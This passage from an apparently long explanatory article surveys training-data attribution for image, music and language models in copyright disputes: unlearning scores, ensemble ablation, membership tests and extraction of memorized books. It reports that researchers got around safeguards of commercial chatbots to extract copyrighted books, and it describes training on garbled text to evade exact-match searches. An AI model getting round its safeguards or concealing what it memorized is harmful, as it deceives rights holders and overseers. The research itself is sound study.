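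This result is discouraging for most claimants. Each training image had a 40 percent chance of being removed, yet the generated pictures hardly changed. The remaining images were enough to produce them, so the pictures were heavily overdetermined. If a few works do matter to a particular picture, random removal will usually miss at least some of them, so an attribution method is useful only if it can find those works.

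### Sony's version

Serrà and colleagues work at Sony AI, the research arm of a company that also owns a record label and a music publisher. Their method, MUCS, also unlearns the output, but it does the unlearning and the scoring differently.

In place of the Fisher penalty, MUCS continues training on the real training images while applying gradient ascent to the output. It minimizes

average loss on training images − 0.2 × (loss on the output, up to a ceiling).

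The ceiling is the average loss of an untrained network with random parameters. Unlearning stops when the loss on the output reaches 95 percent of this ceiling, so pictures that are harder to unlearn get more steps.

Both methods score a training image by comparing the original model's loss on it, L₁, with the unlearned model's loss, L₂. The 2024 method used L₂ − L₁. MUCS uses (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁), which measures the change relative to the size of the losses. Subtraction gives the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, while MUCS scores the first 0.33 and the second 0.09.

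A diffusion model's loss also depends heavily on which noise the software adds to the image. MUCS therefore uses the same 100 noise samples for both losses and for every training image. When the researchers used different noise for each measurement, performance on one dataset fell by 19 percent, while no other change they tested lowered it by more than 6 percent.

The researchers tested MUCS on three collections of images: CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), ArtBench-10 (artworks), and COCO (the collection from the 2024 test). For each of 20 generated pictures, they took the top-ranked 2 percent of the training images. They then removed all 20 sets at once, up to 40 percent of the data, retrained the model, and regenerated the pictures from the same seeds. Six rounds gave 120 pictures per method.

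The score in the table is the chance that a picture regenerated after removing the training examples a method selected is less like the original than one regenerated after removing random examples. A score of 0.5 is no better than random removal, and 1 is perfect. Each score is an average over four measures of similarity.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | Mirrored unlearning | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
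| DAS | Influence function | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK | Influence function | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| CLIP | Similarity search | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO | Similarity search | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Ko and colleagues | Mirrored unlearning | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Mirrored unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS had the highest average on all three collections, but its advantage over similarity search was much smaller on COCO, the most complex one, where it scored 0.757 and a similarity search that did not use the model scored 0.720. If that trend continued on commercial training sets, which are far more varied, unlearning might add little to a simple comparison of pictures. Three small collections are not enough to tell.

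The figures for the 2024 method need caution because they come from a competing team's version of it, with settings tuned only on CIFAR-10 and an image model of a different design. The original worked best when it changed only the weights connecting captions to pictures, and the CIFAR-10 model had no captions. Still, on COCO the method clearly beat DINO similarity in its inventors' test but did far worse than DINO in this one. A court told about "the unlearning method" would need to know whose implementation was used and on what model it had already been shown to work.

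### Images that rank high for everything

The re-implemented 2024 method often ranked the same images highly for different outputs, which may help explain why it failed. For any two generated pictures, its top-ranked sets shared between 26 and 40 percent of their images, compared with 3 to 4 percent for MUCS and 2 percent expected by chance. The re-implementation may have been finding images whose loss rises after almost any change to the model.

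Gradient-based methods have a similar problem. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, applied six of them, plus three variants, to four music models they had trained further on 30,000 ten-second segments of music. In every case, part of the scores was common to all the generated pieces. They removed this part by subtracting each segment's average score over all 480 pieces generated by a model. They then grouped pieces with similar scores and subtracted each group's average, which left the part specific to each piece.

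A song that ranks high for every output may have affected the model as a whole. That would matter for royalties, but it does not connect the song to one disputed lyric. An expert who reports that a song ranks third for the disputed lyric should therefore also report the song's rank for unrelated lyrics.

### A thousand images at a time

Despite its good results, even MUCS cannot yet support a claim about a particular work. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that mirrored unlearning "does not establish a causal relation" from a training image to the output. They rely on earlier experiments showing that results in the two directions, from image to output and from output to image, are correlated.

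The method would also produce a ranking for a photograph that no model made. The researchers could unlearn a holiday snapshot taken yesterday, and some training images would still rank highest. Ko and colleagues did something close to this when they applied their method to test images that classifiers had to label. A training image's high ranking therefore doesn't prove that the output was derived from it.

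The retraining test measures causation, but only for sets of images. On CIFAR-10, 2 percent of the training data is 1,000 images. If ten of them accounted for the whole effect and the other 990 did nothing, the method would still pass the test. Each retraining also removed the images chosen for 19 other pictures, so some of the change in a picture may have come from removing those. A photographer whose image ranked 400th could say that it belonged to a set that mattered, but this would not show that the picture would have been different without that one image.

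There is some evidence that unlearning can identify single images. When Ko and colleagues unlearned a training image on CIFAR-10, their method ranked that image first every time. Influence functions calculated with LiSSA ranked it first at most 45 percent of the time. But a claimant with an exact copy hardly needs unlearning, because anyone can compare the two pictures.

The methods also rank different images as most influential. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked 2 percent of images from eight methods on ArtBench-10, and almost no two methods had more than 35 percent of these images in common. The main exception was D-TRAK and DAS, which are closely related and overlapped by 61 percent. MUCS and DAS, the two best methods in the retraining test on ArtBench-10, overlapped by 32.5 percent. MUCS and the re-implemented 2024 method overlapped by 6 percent.

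Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. If many different sets of 1,000 images would each change the picture when removed, two methods could find different sets and both pass the test. That is plausible for pictures with many partial sources. But each side in a lawsuit could then hire an expert with a validated method and a different list. Combining the rankings improved the results on COCO, from 0.757 to 0.801, but made them worse on CIFAR-10.

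### Songs and text

Choi, Koo and colleagues, also at Sony AI, applied the 2024 method to a text-to-music model in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). The model's training set contained 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours. They generated 16 two-minute pieces and ranked every training track for each one. Ranking took about five hours per piece on eight high-end processors.

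The researchers did not retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks, so nobody knows whether those tracks influenced the output. Instead, they compared the unlearning scores with those of other methods. The correlation was 0.56 with a similarity search on the model's internal activity and 0.32 with CLEWS, a program that recognizes different versions of the same piece. The disagreement could mean that unlearning finds influences listeners would miss, or that many of its scores are noise.

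The press coverage went much further, repeating a claim that the technology could report that a song was 30 percent Beatles and 10 percent Queen, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026). The article points out that the method scores tracks and does not produce percentages for artists. It also estimates the computing cost at about $250 per generated track. *ARIA* (2026), a study of how to check such methods for music, states that establishing causal influence at the level of a single track "remains future work". It adds that a single score cannot satisfy courts, which need to separate a song's expression from its ideas.

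For language models, the best results are for whole datasets. Isonuma and Titov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four invented tasks and tested it with questions such as which number comes after 0, answered in digits. One training dataset had the same kind of question answered in words, and another had a different kind answered in digits. Retraining without each dataset showed that the kind of question mattered more than the form of the answer. Direct and mirrored unlearning both gave the same result, while older methods tended to overrate the dataset that only looked similar or underrate the ones that helped.

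They also estimated the influence of eight pretraining datasets on toxic, biased and false output from a 125-million-parameter model. Their estimates were again closer to the results of retraining than those of older methods. In these comparisons, each retrained model got the same number of training steps, so other text replaced whatever was removed. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of the kind of text rather than its quantity.

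### Has the model really forgotten?

All of these methods assume that unlearning removes roughly the right information. Wang and colleagues tried to check this by regenerating pictures after unlearning. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the target pictures had an average similarity of 0.65 to their originals, compared with 0.89 for unrelated pictures, which suggests the change was fairly well targeted. But the information behind the target picture may remain, because a model can stop producing a picture from one caption and seed while keeping most of what it learned from the relevant images. Wang and colleagues describe directly evaluating unlearning in large generative models as an open problem.

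Choi and colleagues found that unlearning can go badly wrong without any obvious sign. They unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time and checked whether each track's own loss rose more than any other track's, as it should. With good settings, it did. But the software pads short tracks with silence, and when the researchers didn't exclude it, the model mostly unlearned silence, and the unlearned track ranked about 6,600th on average by rise in loss. When they changed only the weights that had worked best for pictures in 2024, the average rank was 103. The overall quality of the music stayed the same in all of these cases, so a test of quality would not have revealed the problem.

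They could find good settings because they knew which track should come first. Isonuma and Titov likewise chose their settings on a dataset where they had already measured the true effects, and they found the mirrored method relatively sensitive to the size and number of unlearning steps. In a dispute over one lyric, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so two experts could reasonably choose different settings and get different rankings.

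MUCS also changes the model much more than leaving out a work would. It stops when the model predicts the output almost as badly as an untrained network. A language model trained without the songwriter's song would still predict her lyric far better, because it would have learned English and trained on other songs. The scores may still rank works usefully, but they do not estimate how much less probable the lyric would have been without her song. Exact removal requires retraining, or an ensemble of models each trained on a different part of the data, which the developer would have had to build from the start.

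## What happens to an output when a work is removed from training?

Retraining a model without the work is the reference test for attribution, because a claim of causal derivation is about what a model that never trained on the work would produce. An expert can give the retrained model the same prompt and random draw as the original and compare the two outputs. Influence functions and unlearning are used to estimate what the retrained model would do without retraining it in full.

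Few researchers retrain models without particular works on a large scale, because it takes so much computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. *GUDA*, a method for estimating what a group of training images contributed to a picture, adjusts the finished model instead, because retraining without each group in turn usually takes too much computing. Showing that no work in a training set mattered is even harder, because it requires training a separate model without each work.

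In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*) that the more images a model trains on, the less any one of them affects any particular picture it generates. They call this attribution decay. To avoid retraining, they built models with parts they could switch off.

### Switching off every model that saw an image

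*Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, a 2024 preprint by Dai and Gifford, describes a diffusion ensemble, which is a set of diffusion models each trained on a different selection of the data. At each step of generating a picture, every model predicts the noise, and the ensemble uses the average prediction. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a particular training image, the researchers switch off the models that trained on it and regenerate the picture from the same starting noise.

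This works only if switching off those models doesn't also completely remove some other image. Suppose there are four models and six images. Image A is used to train models 1 and 2, B to train 1 and 3, C to train 1 and 4, D to train 2 and 3, E to train 2 and 4, and F to train 3 and 4. Switching off models 1 and 2 removes A completely, but each of the other five images was also used to train model 3, model 4 or both.

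The number of images an ensemble can cover grows much faster than the number of models in it. Most of the preprint's ensembles had 22 models, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 models out of 22, so 22 training runs can cover that many images. One collection had works by 2,108 artists, and training a model on it took a few days. At two days per model, retraining once without each artist would take one machine more than eleven years, compared with 44 days for the ensemble.

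Gifford told MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that all earlier methods were approximate and that this one is exact. It is exact in the important sense that the remaining models never trained on the image, so none of its influence can remain, as some can after unlearning. These models are also unchanged, so the comparison introduces no new training randomness.

But Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* that the result is a smaller ensemble than one retrained without the image. In the example above, removing A also removes half the models. Both remaining models were trained on F, while B, C, D and E were each used to train only one. Some of the change in the picture will come from this. It probably makes the measured effect of a removal too large, so it does not explain why Dai and Gifford found such small effects.

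### The counterfactual radius

For one generated picture, the researchers can produce a whole set of alternatives, each showing what the ensemble would have drawn without one item. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original picture and the alternative that differs from it most:

radius(y) = the largest value of d(y, y₋ₛ) over all items s.

Here y is the original picture, y₋ₛ is the picture regenerated without item s, and d measures how much the two pictures differ, for example by the total difference between their pixels. An item can be a single image or everything by one artist. The radius is large if removing at least one item changed the picture a lot, and small if no single removal did.

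If the radius is zero, the preprint calls the picture unattributable. This can happen when every pixel is either black or white. In one test, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same whichever batch of roughly 300 training digits the researchers removed. In ordinary pictures, at least one pixel nearly always changes slightly, so the preprint calls a picture nearly unattributable if its radius is below a threshold that depends on the context.

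The measure describes the picture as a whole. A signature or a small distinctive ornament covers few pixels, so it could disappear without adding much to a pixel-based radius. A claimant whose case depends on such a detail would need a measure of that detail.

### Attribution decay

The 2026 study covered 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, according to Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, in his Kaptur commentary *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. The images came from seven public collections and included small photographs, celebrities' faces and paintings.

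MIT reports that the radius shrinks as the training set grows, following an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. If that factor were 2, going from 1,000 images to 100,000 would cut the radius to a quarter. A power law never reaches zero, so it predicts that effects become too small to notice but don't disappear.

The researchers also removed larger units, taking out every image of one person in six ensembles and every work by one artist in two. Kaptur describes a picture generated by a model trained on 1,336 artworks. The training image most like it was a painting from the 1400s, credited to either Rogier van der Weyden or Robert Campin. When the researchers took out all of Campin's works, the generated picture changed a great deal. A picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks hardly changed when the researchers removed everything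 by Thomas Jones from the training data.

Even all of one artist's works made up only a small part of these collections. The preprint's figures work out at an average of fewer than two works per artist in the smaller collection and about 24 in the larger one, or 0.05 percent of the total. Removing so few works may be a fair test for an obscure painter, but not for one whose pictures are all over the web.

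Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay. Because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, they tried removing a constant share of the data, and the decay persisted. It also persisted when they held the number of passes through the data constant, when the models took text prompts or category labels, and under four measures of similarity. The evidence across similarity measures was weaker in the preprint, where the trend was clear for pixel differences but not statistically significant for two of the four measures meant to track what people see.

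### Does averaging weaken the effect?

A more serious worry is that the ensemble itself reduces the influence of single images, which makes it poorly suited to measuring copying. If some of its models have memorized a painting, averaging their predictions with those of models that never trained on it pulls the output back towards something more ordinary. Murata and colleagues mention another method that combines models trained on separate parts of the data to limit the risk of reproducing protected content.

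To test whether ensembles alone caused the decay, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate diffusion models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits. The decay appeared there too, so ensembles are not its only cause. But handwritten digits are simple and much alike, and the results for faces and paintings still depend on the ensembles.

The preprint had already compared the two approaches, switching models off and retraining, on sets of 384 images. For each generated picture, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. In one comparison, the two lists shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 pictures when the researchers switched models off and for 283 when they retrained. Chance would give about 159. The two approaches therefore behave alike overall, though this doesn't show that they would pick the same images.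 The researchers' faster approximation gave 838, far above both figures, so an expert who used it could not rely on the evidence supporting the exact method.

Gifford told MIT that companies need to revise their existing commercial models to take advantage of this research before they can claim that the models' outputs are not derivative.

### From "no single image" to "no source"

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. Gifford suggested to MIT that the models are creative and that their outputs may "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data."

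The preprint is more careful. It calls each unchanged picture a "certificate of non-attributability", and the picture does show that the model did not *need* the item in question. But the item may still have been a source, because of overdetermination, meaning that several examples would each have been enough. In the earlier example of a chorus on 40 web pages, every page would get a certificate, even though the model learned the chorus only from those pages.

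Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, quotes Dai on the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Dai also told Yavuz that the model would not exist if every artist withdrew their work. So each certificate may be correct about its own item, but it would still be false that the items together contributed nothing.

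Murata and colleagues, mostly at Sony, gave a clear example of this in November 2026. They gave an existing image model nine small add-ons, each trained on invented material from one source. The sources were four artists and five characters. They could remove a source by leaving out its add-on, and in every case they checked, the resulting pictures were bit-for-bit identical to those from a model assembled without that source. They then added near-duplicates, or twins, of two characters.

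With all the sources in training, the right character appeared in 75 percent of the pictures meant to show one of the twinned characters. The figure was 73 percent without one twin, 76 percent without the other, and zero without both. Removing one twin raised the model's loss on the original picture by less than half as much as removing both. Similarly, when the researchers removed one of two artists who covered the same subject, the other artist's style replaced the removed artist's in most pictures.

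This experiment was small and used synthetic sources, and another AI model judged whether the character was present. It is still enough to show that two sources can be indispensable as a pair even though each looks irrelevant on its own.

### Many copies of one work, or many similar works

According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features that shape a model's behaviour occur many times across a large training set, so removing one item leaves plenty of others with the same features. If this is right, overdetermination is both an objection to their argument and their explanation for the decay.

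Legally, it matters why the features are redundant. Thousands of portraits have soft light falling on a cheek, and no photographer owns that. If a picture depends only on such features, Dai and Gifford's conclusion seems right, and nobody in particular can claim the picture. But a training set can also contain thousands of reproductions of one painting. Removing a single file has the same negligible effect in both cases, so a test that removes one file at a time cannot distinguish features nobody owns from a work that has been copied many times.

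Press coverage has tended to blur the distinction between removing one file of a work and removing the work itself. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* said that an output can look exactly like an artist's work and stay the same after that work is removed from the training data. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a model might still produce something like a Picasso without any of Picasso's work. Melcher objects that a recognizable copy of a particular painting must come from information about that painting. The test removes one file, but the work remains in the training data through other reproductions, crops and descriptions.

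Dai similarly told Yavuz that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could still generate something like it if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Yavuz adds that a company could then argue that the original was not part of the data behind the output. That argument would be weak if the traces carried Hockney's expression into the model, because copying a copy of a painting is still copying the painting.

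A fair removal test would therefore remove every trace of the work at once. The ensemble is badly suited to this unless someone identifies the traces before training. Each image was used to train half of the 22 models. If the researchers assigned images to models at random, removing two images would leave an average of five or six models trained on neither, and removing five would leave no models about half the time. To test a work with 40 copies, the researchers would have to treat the copies as one item from the start, as they did with artists. They report that they did not consider removing several sources in combination.

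Other experiments show that removing groups of images does affect outputs at this scale. When Wang and colleagues retrained a model on a collection near the top of Dai and Gifford's range, removing 500 well-chosen photographs had a clearly larger effect than removing 500 at random. In the preprint, removing a whole category, such as every image of one digit, generally made models draw that category less often, whether the researchers retrained the model or switched parts of it off. These groups were not copies of one work, so the experiments show only that a picture can depend heavily on a small part of the training data even when no single image in that part stands out.

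### Disputed pictures are not typical pictures

The largest training set in the study is about 6,000 times smaller than the billion or so images used to train a commercial model. For a typical picture, this gap supports Dai and Gifford's argument, because the radius should shrink as the training set grows. The preprint extended its trend line to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see, though that is hundreds of times the size of the largest set it tested.

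But people sue over pictures that resemble their work, and those aren't typical outputs. Kaptur reports that, according to the study itself, commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 pictures would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including one. In the preprint, the full set of alternatives was computed for 100 pictures for most ensembles, and for only six for two of the largest. An average over such samples can describe ordinary outputs very well and still miss the rare copies that people sue over.

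Memorized works can depart from the trend in two ways. If a distinctive image appears once in the data and the model has memorized it, removing that image should change the output a great deal, since the model could not have learned to make it from anything else. If the image appears hundreds of times, removing one copy should change almost nothing, but removing all of them should change a great deal. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so the second case may be more common.

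This is a problem for a safeguard that Dai and Gifford propose, in which a developer would generate many pictures, measure the radius of each and keep only those below a threshold. The filter should catch a copy of an image that appears once in the training data, but it could easily pass a copy of a famous photograph that appears hundreds of times, because removing any one file would barely change the output. Grouping the duplicates first would fix this, if the developer could find them all.

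Developers often remove duplicates from training data to reduce memorization. Dai and Gifford suggest that this might make outputs easier to attribute, because fewer images would have a duplicate to take their place when removed. The same removal test could therefore give different results for the same painting depending on how thoroughly the developer had removed duplicates, which has nothing to do with whether the model copied the painting.

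### Songs, articles and books

Dai and Gifford tested only image-generating models. MIT describes the question as still open for large language models, which are at the centre of the best-known copyright cases. If redundancy explains the decay, language models should show it too, because web text is full of repetition.

Experiments on small language models fit this idea but don't test it directly. *MathaMAGICal* retrained models 48 times, leaving out 1 percent of the training text each time. The typical change in loss on other text was 0.08 percent of the remaining loss early in training and about 1.1 percent later. That is small for 1 percent of the data, but the experiment measured loss on test passages, not whether the models would still write a particular sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the relevant sentences, their models often lost a grammatical pattern but seldom a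 fact.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for interesting models, leaving courts to assess copying by other means. He is probably right about lyrics that only sound like the songwriter's work. But if a long passage matches her song word for word, removing every copy of the song from training should make that passage extremely improbable, because songs that merely resemble hers could not have taught the model the exact sequence.

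## Can memorization and membership tests prove copying instead?

A claimant may not need an attribution score if she can prove two simpler facts, that the developer trained the model on her song and that the model can reproduce it. Proof of training would establish access, and reproduction of a long, distinctive passage comes close to striking similarity.

### Was the song in the training data?

The best evidence that a work was in the training data is the developer's own records. For example, Meta is known to have trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks, so researchers who test Llama on those books know they were in the training data. But a list of files can miss a work. Saha, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Access–Similarity Lens* that a training set may contain a work's protected expression without containing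 the work itself, and that nobody may know in advance which files to look for. A song, for instance, might be there only as a fan's transcription and quotations in reviews.

Without the records, a claimant can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given work was in a model's training set. Most such tests check whether the model fits the work suspiciously well. Saha and colleagues describe the test as a game. The developer flips a coin and trains a model with the song if it lands heads, or without the song if it lands tails. The claimant then examines the model and guesses which it was. Two numbers measure how good her method is:

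- true-positive rate = the probability that she flags a model trained with the song
- false-positive rate = the probability that she flags a model trained without it

Interpreting a flag requires both rates, since a method that flags every model has a true-positive rate of 100 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the true-positive rate is 60 percent and the false-positive rate is 1 percent. A flag is then 60 times as likely if the model trained on the song than if it didn't. Depending on the other evidence, the flag might raise the probability that the model trained on the song from 50 percent to about 98 percent, or from 0.1 percent to only about 6 percent.

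The false-positive rate is hard to establish because it measures how often the test flags models trained without the song, and the developer never built one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, an expert would have to train about 300 comparable models without the song and find that the test flags none of them. That is not feasible for a large commercial model.

Researchers usually run the test instead on works that appeared too late for the model to have trained on them. But newer texts also differ from older ones in their subjects, names and slang, so a method that appears to detect membership may only be detecting the date. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers that found such flaws in published evaluations, and one that describes membership as inherently blurry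 for ordinary language because so much text overlaps.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, built a more careful version. They score the suspected work and N similar works that the model has not seen, called controls. If k of the controls score at least as high as the suspected work, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the work, p is 0.001. If the work was not in the training data and was otherwise like the controls, the chance of a p-value that low would be at most one in a thousand.

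The test was run on OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from 2024. It measured the probability the model assigned to 50 tokens of each passage, given the 50 tokens before them. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, the test flagged about 2.7 percent of the passages known to be in the training data. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that it wasn't, because the test missed more than 97 percent of the passages that were.

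The controls were still newer than the tested passages, so the result depends on Wikipedia's prose being as predictable in 2024 as it was before. The error rate is also per passage, so a publisher who tested 10,000 articles at 0.1 percent should expect about ten false flags even if the developer had used none of them.

### Searching the training data for an output's words

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the words of an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds for a typical response. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up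 a word in a dictionary.

The tool finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the long ones that contain unusual words and shows up to ten documents containing each. In a Tolkien-style story, it traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about the Hobbits.

That match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that document, or even that a model was involved. The search doesn't use the model's parameters, so it would have returned the same documents if a person had typed the same story. The OLMoTrace team warns users not to interpret the documents as the cause of the output. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

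How much a match helps the songwriter depends on its length and on where else the words appear. If a whole verse of the output appears in the training data only on her page, the verse has few other possible sources. A match on a six-word phrase found in thousands of documents shows only that the phrase is common.

### Text that a model completes after its removal

The experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues show why a court should be wary if a developer runs the same search, finds no match and argues that its model cannot have copied the song.

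They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then looked for training documents whose first 25 tokens, given as a prompt, made the model produce the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete about 152,000 of these 50-token sequences. They deleted every exact copy of the sequences from the data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of them.

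The main reason was that the data still contained near-copies. The researchers searched for the sources of a few surviving sequences, picked at random, and found close variants every time. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1 percent of sequences survived, and the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively producing a distinctive passage by itself.

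The 40 percent figure therefore isn't evidence that models often reinvent text they have not seen. Much of that text may also have been of little interest. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same experiment on a smaller OLMo model, many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to treating such sequences as unseen, since the model had trained on near-duplicates. They are right for copyright purposes, because reproducing a song from a near-duplicate is still copying the song.

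A search for exact matches is also easy to defeat deliberately. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for their models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article and a post about language models, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one set, they replaced every second token with a random one. After brief training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word, though none of the versions preserved two consecutive tokens of it. A developer could use this method to prevent a search from finding a text in the training data and still have a model that reproduces it.

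### The argument from chance

The argument for treating extraction of a memorized work as proof of copying is that a long enough match cannot be a coincidence. To measure this for a particular passage, researchers give the model the preceding text and record the probability it assigns to the true next token. They add that token to the text and repeat. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product

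p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Testers don't have to generate any text, but they need the model's probabilities. Open models provide these. With commercial models, outsiders often see only the generated text and have to prompt the model repeatedly.

Differences in probability per token compound over a long passage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the tokens in a 50-token passage of the songwriter's lyric an average probability of 0.98 (the geometric mean). It will then produce the passage in about 36 percent of attempts, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If a comparable model that never trained on the song gave those tokens an average of 0.3, it would produce the passage about 7 times in 10²⁷ attempts.

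The model that trained on the song is then about 5 × 10²⁵ times as likely to produce the passage as a model that did not. In the earlier example of a composer who had almost certainly never heard a song, the claimant needed a resemblance more than 999 times as likely with copying as without it. The ratio here is more than 10²⁰ times that threshold.

Short passages are much weaker evidence. Suppose the passage is a stock phrase of ten tokens, and a model that never trained on the song would give each token a probability of 0.8. That model would produce the phrase about 11 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the model that did train on the song, so the ratio falls to less than 8.

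Any such calculation is weakest in its figure for a model that was not trained on the song, since that model does not exist. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimated this figure using works that a real model was not trained on. They paired books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same writers, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and measured the probability of every 50-token passage in both. After they removed old quotations from the newer books, even the most predictable passage in each newer book had a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. An average of 0.3 per token is therefore a fairly generous assumption for unseen prose.

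At those thresholds, the model had memorized passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*. A fourth pair, built around the thriller *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorization. However, each threshold is just the highest score in one other book, which is not enough to give a false-positive rate like the one reported for Wikipedia.

A living songwriter can supply good controls by writing new songs or offering unreleased ones. As the researchers observe, Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new stories to serve as controls.

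### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction for 200 books and 14 open models. They divided each book into overlapping passages, starting a new one every ten characters, and counted a passage as extracted if the model would produce its last 50 tokens at least once in a thousand attempts. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

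The exceptions were striking. The table shows the share of two books covered by passages above a given probability. All three models had trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
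| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Averages hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984*. Given the first few words of the first Harry Potter book, it also generated the whole book in order, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The table also shows that membership in the training data proves little about memorization. Pythia also trained on Harry Potter, but hardly any of the book can be extracted from it.

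Commercial products have filters and safety training that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial products in August and September 2025. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. They recovered no more than 10 percent of most of the eleven in-copyright books they tried.

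These results contradict the claim that language models store only general patterns. They help a typical author much less, because the amount memorized from that author's book is probably closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than Harry Potter.

### What else could explain a match

The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches produce many false positives. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for only the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it got 7.5 percent exactly right. It also got about 1.8 percent right for passages from 2024, which it had not been trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. When asked for 50 tokens, it completed almost none of the 2024 passages correctly.

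This is an obstacle for songs, because a chorus can easily be shorter than 37 words. The songwriter could still rely on a short passage if it were unusual enough, but she would need controls to show that it was.

A long match can also come from a source other than the claimant's copy. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole in-copyright books, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These were famous quotations that also appear widely online, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same well-known passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Extracting those passages would be poor evidence that a developer had used the book, though the expression is still Morrison's whatever its source in the training data.

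Finally, the words may have come from the prompt. A capable chatbot told to repeat a paragraph will do so whether or not it was trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, and the success rates were equal. An expert therefore needs the full record of the conversation, including any web pages the chatbot retrieved while answering. If the lyric was on one of those pages, the chatbot may well have copied it, but the match would not show that training contributed.

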